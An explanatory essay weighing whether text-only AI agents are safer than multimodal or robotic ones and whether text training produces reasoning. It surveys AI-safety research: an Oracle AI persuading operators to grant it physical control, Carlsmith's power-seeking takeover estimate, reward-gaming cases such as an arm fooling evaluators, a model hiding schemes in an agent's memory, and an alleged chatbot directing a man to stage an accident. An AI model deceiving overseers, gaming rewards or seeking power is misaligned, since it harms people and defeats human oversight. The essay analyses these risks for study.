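# Are text-only AI agents less dangerous than multimodal or embodied ones, and does training on text produce general reasoning?

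## The two questions and what "text-only" can mean

An AI agent is a computer program in which a trained model chooses what to do next to complete a task. Some agents receive and produce only text. Others also take in images or sound, and some control a robot. Researchers disagree about whether text-only agents are less dangerous than ones that process images or control a robot. They also disagree about whether a model trained only on text learns general reasoning that would also work outside text.

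The dispute about danger centres on a claim by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote that systems which simply give a recommendation to a person, such as speech systems, "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm". They contrasted these with systems that have direct control over the world, such as machines that run an industrial process, which can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee. The paper sets out research problems on accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed systems, and names three trends that could make accidents worse: the spread of reinforcement learning (training by reward), more complex agents and surroundings, and growing autonomy. The claim appears in the discussion of autonomy. They hedged it twice and gave no argument for it, and it reads more as an aside about the systems of the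 day than as a forecast.

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind wrote *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) soon after OpenAI's large text model GPT-3 appeared. They suggested that safety researchers had given text systems little attention, perhaps because of a perception that such systems could do little serious harm. They cited the 2016 paper for that perception and challenged it. They defined a language agent as a machine-learning system whose only actions are natural-language text, with no control of physical actuators (motors, valves and the like), and a delegate agent as one that a person entrusts with taking physical actions on their behalf. They thought language agents were arguably safer than delegate agents but could still deceive and manipulate people.

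Kenton and colleagues conceded that the distinction between language agents and delegate agents can be fuzzy, since somebody could connect a language agent's output to actuators. The distinction also leaves out agents that write computer commands and have them run, a gap that matters more now than it did in 2021. Such an agent produces text, but in a synthetic language, and Kenton and colleagues focused on natural language. It also addresses a machine, whereas their language agent communicates with a human. It isn't a delegate agent either, because it takes no physical action.

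### Four senses of the word

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "text-only". It can describe the data a model learned from, the inputs it accepts, the outputs it produces, or the tools connected to it, meaning the programs, accounts and devices that carry out what it writes. These can vary separately. A model trained on photographs may receive only text in use, and a model that has never processed an image can send commands to a machine. It is least confusing to call an agent text-only when it receives and produces only text, and to state its training data separately.

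The simplest case is Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), presented in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020). Meena learned from 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. It took up to seven turns of a chat as input and replied to the person in the chat. It was text-only in every sense, and the 2016 claim seems most natural for a system like this.

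An image-reading assistant differs from a text-only one in the input it accepts. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists text, images, audio and video as inputs and only text as output. Someone who photographs a letter and asks for a summary gets text back, as Meena's users did.

The robot planner in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) has almost the same inputs and outputs, taking in text, images, video and audio and producing text. But its purpose is to reason about space and time for robots, coordinate their tools and detect whether an action succeeded. Other software has to turn the text into motion. Google DeepMind also restricts how the model's output is used, telling users not to employ the model in safety-critical work such as healthcare or transport, where a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death or injury.

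With a coding agent at a command line added, the four systems compare as follows.

| System | Learned from | Takes in | Produces | What acts on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena, a 2020 chatbot | Text | Text | Text | The person in the chat |
| Coding agent at a command line | Text and code; in most leading 2026 models, images too | Text | Text | A computer's files, programs and network |
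| Gemini 3.1 Pro as a reading assistant | Several kinds of data | Text, images, audio, video | Text | The person who asked |
| Robot planned by Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Several kinds of data, with added tasks in physical reasoning | Text, images, audio, video | Text | The robot's control software |

Every row has the same entry in the "Produces" column, so anyone who judges danger by that column alone will put Meena and the robot planner in the same class.

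The size of an agent's action space, the set of outputs it can directly produce, is a poor guide to its effects. An example from Amodei and colleagues illustrates this well. In discussing empowerment, a measure of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, they imagined an agent that can press or not press a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses. The agent scores low on this measure because its choice is a single bit, despite the scale of the possible effect. Conversely, an agent whose actions a bystander writes down gets the maximum score, even if its impact is low. Amodei and colleagues used the button example to criticize a proposed safety penalty and did not apply it to speech systems, but it is relevant to those systems too.

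### How written commands change files and servers

*Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that work mainly through a terminal, the window in which a user types commands to a computer. The model writes a command. The harness, an ordinary program that surrounds the model, enforces any rules about what the model may run and passes the command to a shell, which interprets it. The command takes effect in the runtime, which holds the files, running programs and permissions. The computer responds in text, with printed output, error messages, and an exit code that indicates success or failure. The model reads this and writes the next command. Bin and colleagues note that an agent can edit files, install software, launch services and reach remote machines this way.

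*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in its description of a tool that passes the model's command to a standard shell. The description lists the tool's side effects as "anything the command does", including file creation, network calls and package installs. The harness does not track which files a command has changed. By default, it blocks some destructive commands, including forced deletion of whole folders, use of administrator rights, and sending code to a remote repository. Commands that only read, such as listing a folder, run without a permission request. Any safety in this arrangement comes from the permission rules and the isolation of the workspace, not from the fact that the model writes text.

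*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a typical task in which an agent must set up a server that stores code and pushes it to a web server on a given port. Test programs then check whether files exist and services respond. An agent that succeeds has started a server by producing only text.

### How the models learn, and what "grounding" means

Next-token prediction is the basic training method of large language models. A token is a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters so that the token which actually follows receives a higher probability. For a text of N tokens, training minimises the average loss

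L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of L, which would be 1 for perfect prediction. Meena reached 10.2 with a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, so on average it was about as unsure as someone who picks evenly among ten. There is an equivalent description in terms of compression, which *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) spells out: a lower loss means that an optimal code built on the model's predictions needs fewer bits to store the text. For Meena that comes to roughly 3.4 bits a token, against 13 for blind guessing. Adiwardana and colleagues also found that versions of Meena with lower perplexity gave replies that people more often judged sensible and specific (R² = 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line fit). So better prediction went along with better conversation. Whether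 it also goes along with better reasoning is the matter in dispute.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and a checker passes or fails the final result of each without grading the steps in between. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely, with the aim of maximising the probability of a pass. Terminal-Bench, a standard test for agents at the command line, is mainly used to measure agents, but its tasks illustrate this kind of check. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) explains that each of its 89 tasks consists of an instruction, a self-contained computing environment, a sample solution and a set of tests that a program runs at the end. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cautions that scores based only on the final state reveal little about how an agent got there,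 and points to evidence that rewards of this form can badly misestimate ability. Training against such checks complicates the question of what text training can do, because the model has had feedback from running programs, which no archive of writing can provide, even if every token it processed was text.

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. In a common design, one component converts the image into a sequence of numerical vectors, which the language model processes alongside the vectors that represent words. Developers can add this component to a model that has already learned from text, or they can train on several kinds of data from early on. Only the first approach makes it fairly easy for researchers to see what the text contributed. Other multimodal models produce more than text, such as the one described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*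 (2026), which generates and edits video.

Grounding is the link between a symbol and what it stands for in the world. A person who knows the word "sponge" has usually squeezed one, and some philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that a system without senses or a body cannot have that link. In robotics the word has a more practical meaning. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) calls a planner grounded if its plans take account of the particular robot and its surroundings, so that the robot can carry them out. For each possible next step, SayCan, an early method of this type, multiplies a language model's score for the step, written out in words, by a separate estimate of the chance that the robot can manage it from its present position. In an invented example, the model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "go to the sink" 0.3, but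 the robot is still across the room, with a 0.1 chance of grasping the sponge and a 0.9 chance of reaching the sink. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot heads for the sink. The language model need never have processed an image, because the second estimate accounts for the robot's surroundings. Whether this is also grounding in the philosophers' sense remains a separate question.

### Where the two questions meet

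If training on text produces general reasoning, confining a model to text limits only what it is connected to today. The model already has much of the competence to plan a robot's work, and an engineer can add the missing interface later without starting the training again. If text training instead yields little beyond skill with text, a robot that relied on the model would perform badly, and the confinement would be a more lasting limit on the system. The answer matters most for physical harm, because a coding agent works with files, commands and error messages, which are already text, so even a narrow skill with text could be enough for it to do damage.

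Recent robot trials give some idea of how little is needed to connect an AI model to a robot. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes connecting GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to eight real robot set-ups without training it for any of them. People gave it written notes on matters such as joint limits and camera positions, and for some robots they added hints about where to grip. It had no ready-made "pick" or "place" command. The model succeeded in 17 of 18 trials of picking up and placing rigid objects, and in none of 11 attempts to insert a plug. On a humanoid robot it spent about 90% of each run deliberating. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from a team at the robotics firm Galbot, also reports that the model can generate numerical robot actions itself, but finds a gap between making useful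 decisions about a task and controlling the robot reliably. The connection therefore works for some tasks, though slowly. These trials are poor evidence about training on text because Astra is a multimodal model that sees through the robot's cameras.

Most leading models of 2026 raise the same difficulty. All current Claude models accept text and images, produce text and use tools, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists audio, speech and video as unsupported for both input and output, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives the same text-and-image profile for its successor, Fable 5.2. Even Meta's smallest model, Muse Ember, handles images, audio and video natively, as well as calling tools and fixing code, according to a Meta post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026). These pages mostly list inputs and outputs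 rather than training data, but a model that can read images has almost certainly trained on them. NVIDIA lists web documents, code, images and audio as the training data for Gemma 4, a Google model that anyone can download.

When one of these models works at a command line, it acts entirely through text, but its abilities may come partly from training on images. If it breaks into a server or solves a hard problem, that shows an agent can do so through text, but gives little evidence about whether a model trained only on text could do the same. To isolate the effect of the input, a researcher must give one model the same task and tools twice, presenting the task once as text and once as an image. Isolating the effect of training requires two models that differ only in whether their training data included anything besides text, and few systems now in use allow either comparison.

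## Arguments about what confinement to text prevents

Much of the dispute about danger relies on argument alone because controlled comparisons between text-only agents and other agents are rare. The strongest argument for text-only agents compares two agents with the same aims, ability and surroundings. One can only write text, while the other can write all the same text and also move a robot arm. By leaving the arm still, the second agent can do anything the first does. It could therefore cause the worst outcome that the text-only agent could, and perhaps a worse one.

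This is a subset argument, and the proof takes one line. Write T for the set of plans open to the text-only agent, R for the set open to the agent with the arm, and H(p) for the harm that plan p would do. Every plan in T is also in R, so

max H(p) over T ≤ max H(p) over R,

because adding options to a set can never lower its maximum. The proof doesn't depend on how the agents work or what they want, as long as they match in everything except the arm.

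Kenton and colleagues made a looser version of the argument in 2021, reasoning that an agent limited to text has less ability to take control of its environment, which might avoid some physical harms, accidental or intentional. For example, a robot that misunderstands a request to clear the table may drop a pan of hot oil, while a text-only agent that makes the same mistake writes a useless sentence. The researchers also thought that a more restricted agent would, on the face of it, be easier to control, and took this as a reason to work first on aligning such agents, or getting them to behave as people want.

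They also expected people to find an explanation in ordinary language more intuitive than one from a robot acting in the physical world. But they added that an agent needs some incentive to give true and useful explanations, and that examining a model's internal workings is probably as hard for language agents as for delegate agents. The advantage therefore depends on the agent being honest about itself. Any agent that can write has the same advantage, including a robot that reports in words what it is about to do.

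The subset argument is valid, but it compares only worst cases, and most agents aren't trying to do as much harm as possible. Suppose two agents must get a parcel out of a locked office by morning. One controls a robot with a key and fetches the parcel. The other can only write, so it has to get a night guard to open the door, and it might do so by misleading him. In that case the agent with more actions does less harm, because it can finish the job without deceiving anyone.

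The premises also fail for many real pairs of systems. A warehouse robot may have wheels and a gripper but no email account, while a coding agent has network access but no gripper. Each can carry out plans the other can't, so the argument doesn't show which is more dangerous. The two also usually differ in ability. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, puts typical published success rates for robot foundation models (general-purpose models that control robots) at around 80% to 90% on controlled benchmarks. The paper concedes that today's leading AI systems could more easily get people to do a physical task than use a robot to do it.

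### What people and computers do with text

The argument is hard to use as reassurance because it starts from an agent's direct actions, while harm depends on everything that could happen once people and machines respond to them. For the chatbot Meena, this meant whatever the person in the chat chose to do with its reply. An agent at a command line can also cause whatever its permissions allow.

If the two agents in the original comparison share the same email account and command line, the embodied agent can still bring about every outcome the text-only agent can. But the only outcomes it adds may be those that one robot arm can produce in one room, and if the command line also gives access to the arm's control software, it adds none. A proof that text-only agents are no more dangerous would hold even if the two were almost equally dangerous, so it doesn't show how dangerous text-only agents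 are.

Discussion of this problem predates large language models. Kenton and colleagues trace it to a 2012 paper by Armstrong and colleagues on an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions, and repeat its warning that a sufficiently intelligent agent might persuade its operators to give it physical control. Armstrong and colleagues assumed quite strict confinement, with the system on a single isolated computer, operators able to reset it, and read-only access to background information. They still concluded that such a system, with human or greater intelligence, would be dangerous, though perhaps safer than an unrestricted one. A coding agent with network access is much less confined, so the possible safety benefit they described doesn't directly apply to it, although current agents may also be less intelligent than they assumed.

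A good argument for confinement is that the people a text-only system must rely on often refuse. Coefficient Giving's *understanding and tracking developments in robotics* (2026), a research note from a funder of AI safety work, argues that an AI system would now mostly need humans to cause physical harm, and that the most dangerous actions need several people to agree. Suppose each person whose help a plan requires would agree one time in ten, independently of the others. A plan that needs one helper would then go ahead one time in ten, and a plan that needs four would go ahead one time in 10,000. The real protection is probably weaker, because people's decisions aren't independent and an AI system that talks with millions of people isn't limited to asking four particular ones. But a robot that could do all the work itself would remove this protection.

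The Physical AI Safety Institute illustrates the human bottleneck with a case now in litigation. Google's Gemini allegedly sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport and told him to stage an accident that would destroy a truck. He waited, the truck did not come, and he went home. The white paper contrasts this with a robot, which would not have needed him. But if the allegation is true, the case is also a reason to worry about text, because the man went to the site and, according to the account, left because the truck did not come rather than because he decided to refuse. This is a single disputed allegation, and experiments are needed to measure how often people act on a model's text.

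### Many safe agents and a few dangerous ones

Even if each text-only agent is much safer than each robot, text-only agents as a group may not be. Consider a hypothetical world with one million text-only agents, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm in a given year, and ten thousand robots, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance. The expected number of events is the number of agents multiplied by the chance for each:

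text-only agents: 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 event a year

robots: 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 event a year.

A single text-only agent is a hundred times less likely to cause an event than a single robot, yet the two groups cause the same expected number of events. If failures are independent, each group has about a 63% chance of causing at least one event in the year. Risk per agent is the right measure for deciding whether to install one more agent, but a government trying to predict where next year's accidents will come from should look at the totals.

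The invented figures are based on the assumption that all serious events are equally bad. Multiplying each total by the average harm per event would remove that assumption. If a typical robot accident did ten times the damage, robots would account for ten times the expected damage, but the reverse is just as possible.

The number of agents also depends on their form. Kenton and colleagues observed that companies can often deploy digital technology more easily and quickly than physical products. A robot has to be built and shipped, whereas another copy of a text-only agent needs only some computing capacity. So confinement to text, which makes each agent safer, may also make agents more numerous. If the million text-only agents in the example became ten million, each with the same risk, the expected number of events would be ten a year.

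Copies of one model may also fail together. In the extreme case, a shared flaw affects either every copy in a given year or none. Each year, the text-only agents would then have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a million events at once, and the robots a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing ten thousand. Both groups would still average one event a year, but almost every year would have none, so a long record without any would be poor evidence of safety.

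The security researcher Nicholas Carlini came to worry about AI largely because of scale. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), he recalls a 2019 dinner that OpenAI held to discuss GPT-2, an early text-only model. He attended as Google's representative, intending to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He now thinks he was right about GPT-2, which he believes harmed nobody, but "right for the wrong reasons". In his view, the model was harmless because it was incompetent, and the people who expected harm from later models had the better argument.

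Carlini changed his mind about how capable and cheap models would become, not about confinement to text. His account still bears on confinement, because GPT-2 was as confined as a model can be and he attributes its harmlessness to something else. If he is right, the early record of text-only systems is weak evidence that confinement works. His own examples of harm mostly involve text and data. Fraud that once required hours of a person's research could become nearly free. Systems that make minor mistakes in hiring, renting or banking could do a billion dollars of damage, which might go unnoticed because it would be spread over a few hundred million people at a few dollars each.

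He also describes how text-only agents can remove the human check that Coefficient Giving relies on. A government that wants to monitor its population has so far needed many people to read and listen, and any of them might refuse or talk to the press. A language model can do the reading instead. People remain a bottleneck for physical work, but surveillance is largely information processing, so the agent replaces the people who might have objected. Carlini does not think robots are safe by comparison. He imagines an attacker using a shared flaw, like the one in the example above, to make all the robots in a factory immediately start destroying its products, and points out that nothing could make every human worker there decide to do the same.

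### Agents that keep their beliefs and plans in plain language

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a separate argument that language makes agents safer. They wrote when GPT-4 was among the most advanced models, and by "language agent" they mean a system that repeatedly calls a language model and keeps its beliefs, goals, plans and observations in files of ordinary sentences. Kenton and colleagues use the term differently, so "written-plan agent" is a clearer name for this kind of system.

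Their main example is a group of simulated characters in a virtual town called Smallville, which Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character starts with a written backstory. A program records what the character observes, then prompts the language model to pick out the memories that matter and write a plan for the day based on them. The character acts on the plan, which the program can revise as things happen. One character began the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it canvassing the neighbours, and anyone could have read his reasons for doing so in his files.

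Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that having an agent write its plans with a language model eases three problems. First, designers struggle to express a goal as a mathematical reward. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an experiment in which researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The agent learned to flip the red block over. An agent that plans in writing would receive the instruction in English, and the language model's common sense would rule out flipping. Second, an agent can learn the wrong goal even from a well-chosen reward. One agent trained to open chests with scarce keys kept collecting keys after they had become plentiful. An agent that understands in words what keys are for should stop when it has enough. Third, people can't read a neural network's reasons, but they can read a written plan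 and stop it.

They apply this to an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who in 2021 broke the risk of an AI catastrophe into steps. The table gives his probabilities for the steps after artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level ability) exists, along with two revisions by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
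|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than ones that do | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They go on to disempower humanity permanently | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four together | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The first revision divides Carlsmith's figure by 200 and the second by about five, and the argument does not establish which is more accurate. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini present both as illustrations and estimate the overall reduction at roughly a factor of ten.

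The low figure also depends heavily on what developers choose to build, because the revised probabilities are meant to cover both whether written-plan agents become common and whether they are safe. If there is a 5% chance that developers instead build something with Carlsmith's original 10% risk, that possibility alone contributes 0.5%, ten times the 0.05% total. Believing the low figure therefore requires being almost certain that written-plan agents will become the common design.

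The objections mostly concern the possibility that the language model inside the agent has its own goals and writes plans that secretly serve them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought this unlikely, because nobody tells the model that its answers drive an agent, its parameters don't change while the agent runs, and people could read any scheme it saved in the agent's memory. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that training already weakens the first safeguard. When developers reward a model for its behaviour over long tasks, they in effect tell it that it is part of an agent, and it may learn goals that carry over badly to other situations.

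Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that such a model would have to do three difficult things: work out from an isolated prompt that an agent was asking, devise a way to manipulate that agent, and store the scheme where it could find it later and nobody else would notice. The commenter expected developers to make these things easier by training models specifically for agents and giving them background information and memory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini responded that this would be a different kind of system, and that they had only claimed that some ways of building agents are safer than others. The commenter also doubted that developers would keep to the safer design if another worked better or made more money. They repeated that they claimed only that the design reduced risk, not that it guaranteed safety.

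The commenter's forecast has proved more accurate than the reply. Developers now train models on tasks in which the model acts as an agent, and a model that works at a command line needs to be told which tools it can call, so it has much of the information that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected it to lack. A hidden scheme also might not need to be stored, because a model that forms a plan from one set of notes may form it again from similar notes. The argument for readable plans still holds in a weaker form, since overseers can check written plans, but checking helps only to the extent that the plans match what actually drives the agent's behaviour.

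This argument doesn't favour text-only agents over robots. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected agents that write out their plans to control robots eventually. They thought the future would be much less safe if AI systems handled physical objects without stating their plans in language. By their standard, a robot with a readable plan could be safer than a text-only agent without one.

### Whether values hold up better in text

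Another argument for text-only agents is that errors in an agent's values matter less when it has fewer options. Suppose an agent scores its options almost as a person would, but with some error, and picks the one with the highest score. The more options it has, the more likely it is to pick one that it badly overrates. If all the options are equally good for people and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero, the agent overrates its choice by an average of about 1.5 standard deviations when it picks from 10 options and about 3.2 when it picks from 1,000. The same slightly wrong values might therefore be safe in a chatbot but unsafe in a robot, which has more ways to act on them.

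People who find this argument persuasive tend to worry about vision in particular, since a scene can look right when it isn't. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention an agent that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover its arm between the camera and the ball, which fooled the people judging it. There is also less writing to learn from about handling objects, because most of the rules, such as how to pass someone a knife, are so obvious that people seldom write them down.

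One answer is that an agent doesn't need accurate values if it reliably follows instructions and accepts correction. That would lower the standard for both chatbots and robots, though robots might still have to meet a higher one. A more damaging problem is that the argument assumes text offers few options, but an agent with a network connection has an enormous number, so the argument may apply to it almost as strongly. The argument also combines two possible causes, vision and the number of available actions, which a test should separate. If vision causes the problem, an assistant that only reads images should have it too, and if the number of actions causes it, so should a coding agent.

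### The case that physical AI is neglected

Several recent essays argue that safety researchers have concentrated on text systems and overlooked robots. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) notes that embodied AI, unlike virtual AI, can act in the physical world, and counts physical harm among its significant risks. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research organisation called Convergent Robotics, argue that advanced physical AI inherits the risks of language models and adds new ones. This is the subset argument stated from the side of embodied systems, and it depends on the same condition. They focus mainly on robots with the dexterity that current robots lack.

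A robot's failure usually does local damage, such as one injury or one crash. But it may happen too quickly for anyone to step in, and Alt and colleagues emphasise that the consequences are often irreversible. Operators can hold a text-only agent's command for approval, test it on a copy of the system, or restore a backup afterwards. For a robot, they have only simulations, which never match the real setting exactly. Stopping a robot can also be dangerous, since a drone that shuts down in flight falls. Alt and colleagues add that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet of robots might require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes.

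The difficulty of reversing physical actions is probably the best argument that robots pose a distinct problem, but the difference is one of degree. Nobody can recall a leaked secret, and a message that has persuaded someone has already had its effect. A text-only agent's actions are easier to reverse inside a system that its operators control, but much of that advantage disappears once its output leaves the system.

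The evidence that the safety of AI-enabled robots is neglected is mostly about money and attention. The Physical AI Safety Institute counts more than $18.7 billion raised by companies that build robot models and humanoids, and knows of almost no funding dedicated to the safety of those models. It acknowledges decades of work on safe robotics, but says this mainly covers narrow machines with clearly defined hazards, such as hitting a person who enters a factory robot's workspace. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, reports researchers' view that alignment efforts have focused almost entirely on chatbots. The institute and Convergent Robotics are new organisations seeking support for work on this problem, so they have an interest in describing it as neglected. Kenton and colleagues made the opposite complaint in 2021, and both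 complaints may have been fair at the time.

Text-only agents now depend on people to do physical work, and the protection this provides may also be temporary. Coefficient Giving points out that an AI system would undermine its own survival if it harmed the people who maintain its hardware, but that robots able to do the maintenance would remove this dependence. It cites a finding by the research organisation Epoch AI that the largest models for robotic manipulation are trained with roughly 1% of the computing power used for leading models in other fields. The main constraint appears to be data, which could become more plentiful as companies deploy more robots.

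## Arguments about whether text training rewards reasoning

Text-only agents still need people to do physical work for them, and how long they will need this help depends partly on whether training on text teaches a model to reason. A common view is that a model trained to imitate human writing can become at most as capable as the people who wrote it.

The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against this view in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He said that GPTs, OpenAI's family of text-predicting models, learn to predict text rather than to write it, and that prediction can be much harder. Forging a page of a stranger's diary only requires writing a believable page, while predicting it requires working out what the stranger actually wrote. One commenter on the essay thought the point was less obvious than it looks, and recalled skilled Google engineers who believed that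 even enormous networks could not surpass human level because the internet is written at human level.

The prediction loss makes the argument precise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, and a model that gave the right token a chance of one in a thousand pays 6.9 nats for it. Averaged over text from a source P, the loss of a model Q splits into two parts:

expected loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q).

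H(P), the entropy, is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. KL(P‖Q) is the extra loss that results when the model's probabilities differ from the true ones, and it falls to zero only when they match. Neither term depends on how well humans predict text, so a model that already predicts text as well as any person can still lower its loss.

### A product followed by its factors

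Yudkowsky's clearest example is a list, probably somewhere on the internet, in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list could choose the primes first and multiply them, which is easy. A model that processes the line from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes.

Suppose the primes have ten digits each and the smaller one comes first. There are about 404 million ten-digit primes. A model that knows this but can't factor might treat them all as equally likely, and on the first factor it would pay

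log 404,000,000 ≈ 19.8 nats, or 28.6 bits.

A model that can factor gives the right answer a probability close to 1 and pays almost nothing. (A clever guesser could use the size of the product to narrow the range, but that would usually save only a nat or two.)

Now suppose such a line occurs once per billion tokens. The average gain from learning to factor is

19.8 / 1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000002 nats per token.

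Meena's perplexity of 10.2 corresponds to a loss of about 2.3 nats per token, so learning to factor would improve a loss like Meena's by only roughly one part in a hundred million.

The same line also rewards much easier skills. Once the first factor is given, a model can find the second by division, which lowers its loss on the second factor about as much as factoring lowers it on the first. A model that guesses final digits at random can lower its loss by 0.9 nats by learning that large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Training makes small adjustments that each lower the loss a little, so a model can learn the rule about final digits fairly easily. Factoring has no such gradual path, because a model that has half learned a method usually predicts the factor no better than one that hasn't started.

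Yudkowsky concedes that a GPT won't succeed at this for primes of any significant size. He needs the example only to show that predicting a text can take more intelligence than producing it, and for that it is enough. But people often draw more from the argument, and it helps to separate three claims:

- The loss rewards reasoning, meaning that a model which reasons can reach a lower loss than one which doesn't.
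- Training finds the reasoning, even though it proceeds by small steps in a network of limited size.
- The reasoning is general, so it also works on problems unlike those in the training text.

The factoring example proves that the loss rewards reasoning in at least one case. It does not support the claim that training produces that reasoning and, if anything, is evidence against it.

Most reasoning in ordinary text is easier than factoring and far more common. Suppose an everyday inference, such as working out which of two characters "she" refers to, comes up once per thousand tokens and lowers the prediction loss by half a nat each time. The average reduction is 0.0005 nats per token, about 25,000 times the reduction from factoring. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why rare and difficult examples are a poor guide to what a model will learn. It matters more how often text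 requires a given kind of reasoning and whether a shortcut would do nearly as well.

Yudkowsky also gives examples closer to ordinary text, such as the results section of a scientific paper, which reports what happened in an experiment, and a news story, which reports events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. A predictor also has to anticipate which mistakes people will make without being equally confused itself. He cites a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes of which the text is a shadow. This reasonably describes what a perfect predictor would need, but it is less informative about a real one, because what happens in an experiment or a news story is partly undetermined by earlier text. No amount of reasoning would remove the loss from that part.

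Commenters on the essay disagreed more sharply about chess. One, titotal, imagined a future GPT trained only on games between humans. It would have to focus on predicting what a strong player like Magnus Carlsen would do, and Stockfish, a program built to win, would easily beat it. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, answered that texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. If the game records name the winner first, a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level when told in advance that its side wins. This might work to some extent, but in human games "White wins" is also evidence that Black blundered, so the model might predict bad moves for its opponent rather than brilliant moves for itself. Titotal didn't rule out that such a model could beat the best human, but thought it would still be matching patterns in human games.

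### The same text at different depths

A model can predict text produced by an orderly process without representing that process. For example, three models might predict a harbour's published tide tables equally well. One could learn which digits tend to follow which, another could learn that high tide comes about 50 minutes later each day, and a third could represent the Moon, the Earth's rotation and the shape of the bay. Their loss would be the same, because it depends only on their predictions.

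The argument for deeper models is that real training data is varied. Fishermen's diaries, flood reports, eclipse dates and physics textbooks all bear on the tides, and a network that represents the Moon can reuse much of that representation for each of them. Learning a deeper model would be wasted effort if the tide tables were the only text. Suppose learning surface patterns takes 10 units of the network's capacity for each kind of text, while representing the underlying process takes 60 units once and 2 more for each kind. With five kinds of text, the surface patterns take less capacity, at 50 units against 70, but with ten kinds the deeper representation takes less, at 80 against 100. The loss formula doesn't penalize the use of capacity, but a network's capacity is limited, and whatever it saves in one place it can use to predict something else.

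This is the most plausible reason to think that training on a large and varied collection of text produces some reasoning. It also explains why people might add images or video even if they cared only about language, since varied data makes surface patterns harder to learn. But the argument gives no way to calculate where the crossover lies for a real network, and it may differ by subject, so a model could represent arithmetic well but have only surface patterns for knots.

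The loss also favours common regularities over deep ones. Bad grammar raises the loss on nearly every sentence, whereas a wrong date raises it on only a token or two. So a fluent falsehood can score better than an ungrammatical truth, and a model may devote a lot of capacity to idioms, place names and typical typing errors before it gains much from logic. It may eventually run out of easy regularities to learn, after which its reasoning improves quickly, or there may be so many that no affordable model ever learns them all. The average loss could look much the same in both cases until late, so finding out which is happening requires testing reasoning directly.

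The depth of what a model learns matters for safety as well as ability. A model that has learned only surface patterns can look competent on every familiar question and then fail when the world changes. People would have little warning because they had tested it only on familiar questions.

### Predicting people and thinking like them

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that GPTs are predictors and could eventually become much smarter than people. He thought the training loss left open how a model would do its best thinking. It might reason in order to predict what a human would say, as a detective reasons about a suspect. Or it might reason by predicting what a human would say, reproducing the steps a human would write and reaching good answers because those steps are good.

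Christiano suggested testing how much of a model's ability comes from copying human reasoning steps. The test compares the model's direct prediction of how a news story turns out with the answer it gives when predicting a person who thinks through the story step by step. If the second method gives smarter answers, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. Christiano expected each method to be better in some respects, since a model has absorbed a lot about how news stories turn out that no person could put into words. The difference would disappear as prediction became perfect, but he expected AI to transform the world well before then, so the question has to be settled by experiment.

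If a model relies on reasoning steps copied from text, its reasoning should be less general. It should do best in subjects where people have written their reasoning down, such as mathematics and programming, and worse at tasks where they seldom do, such as carrying a full cup across a room.

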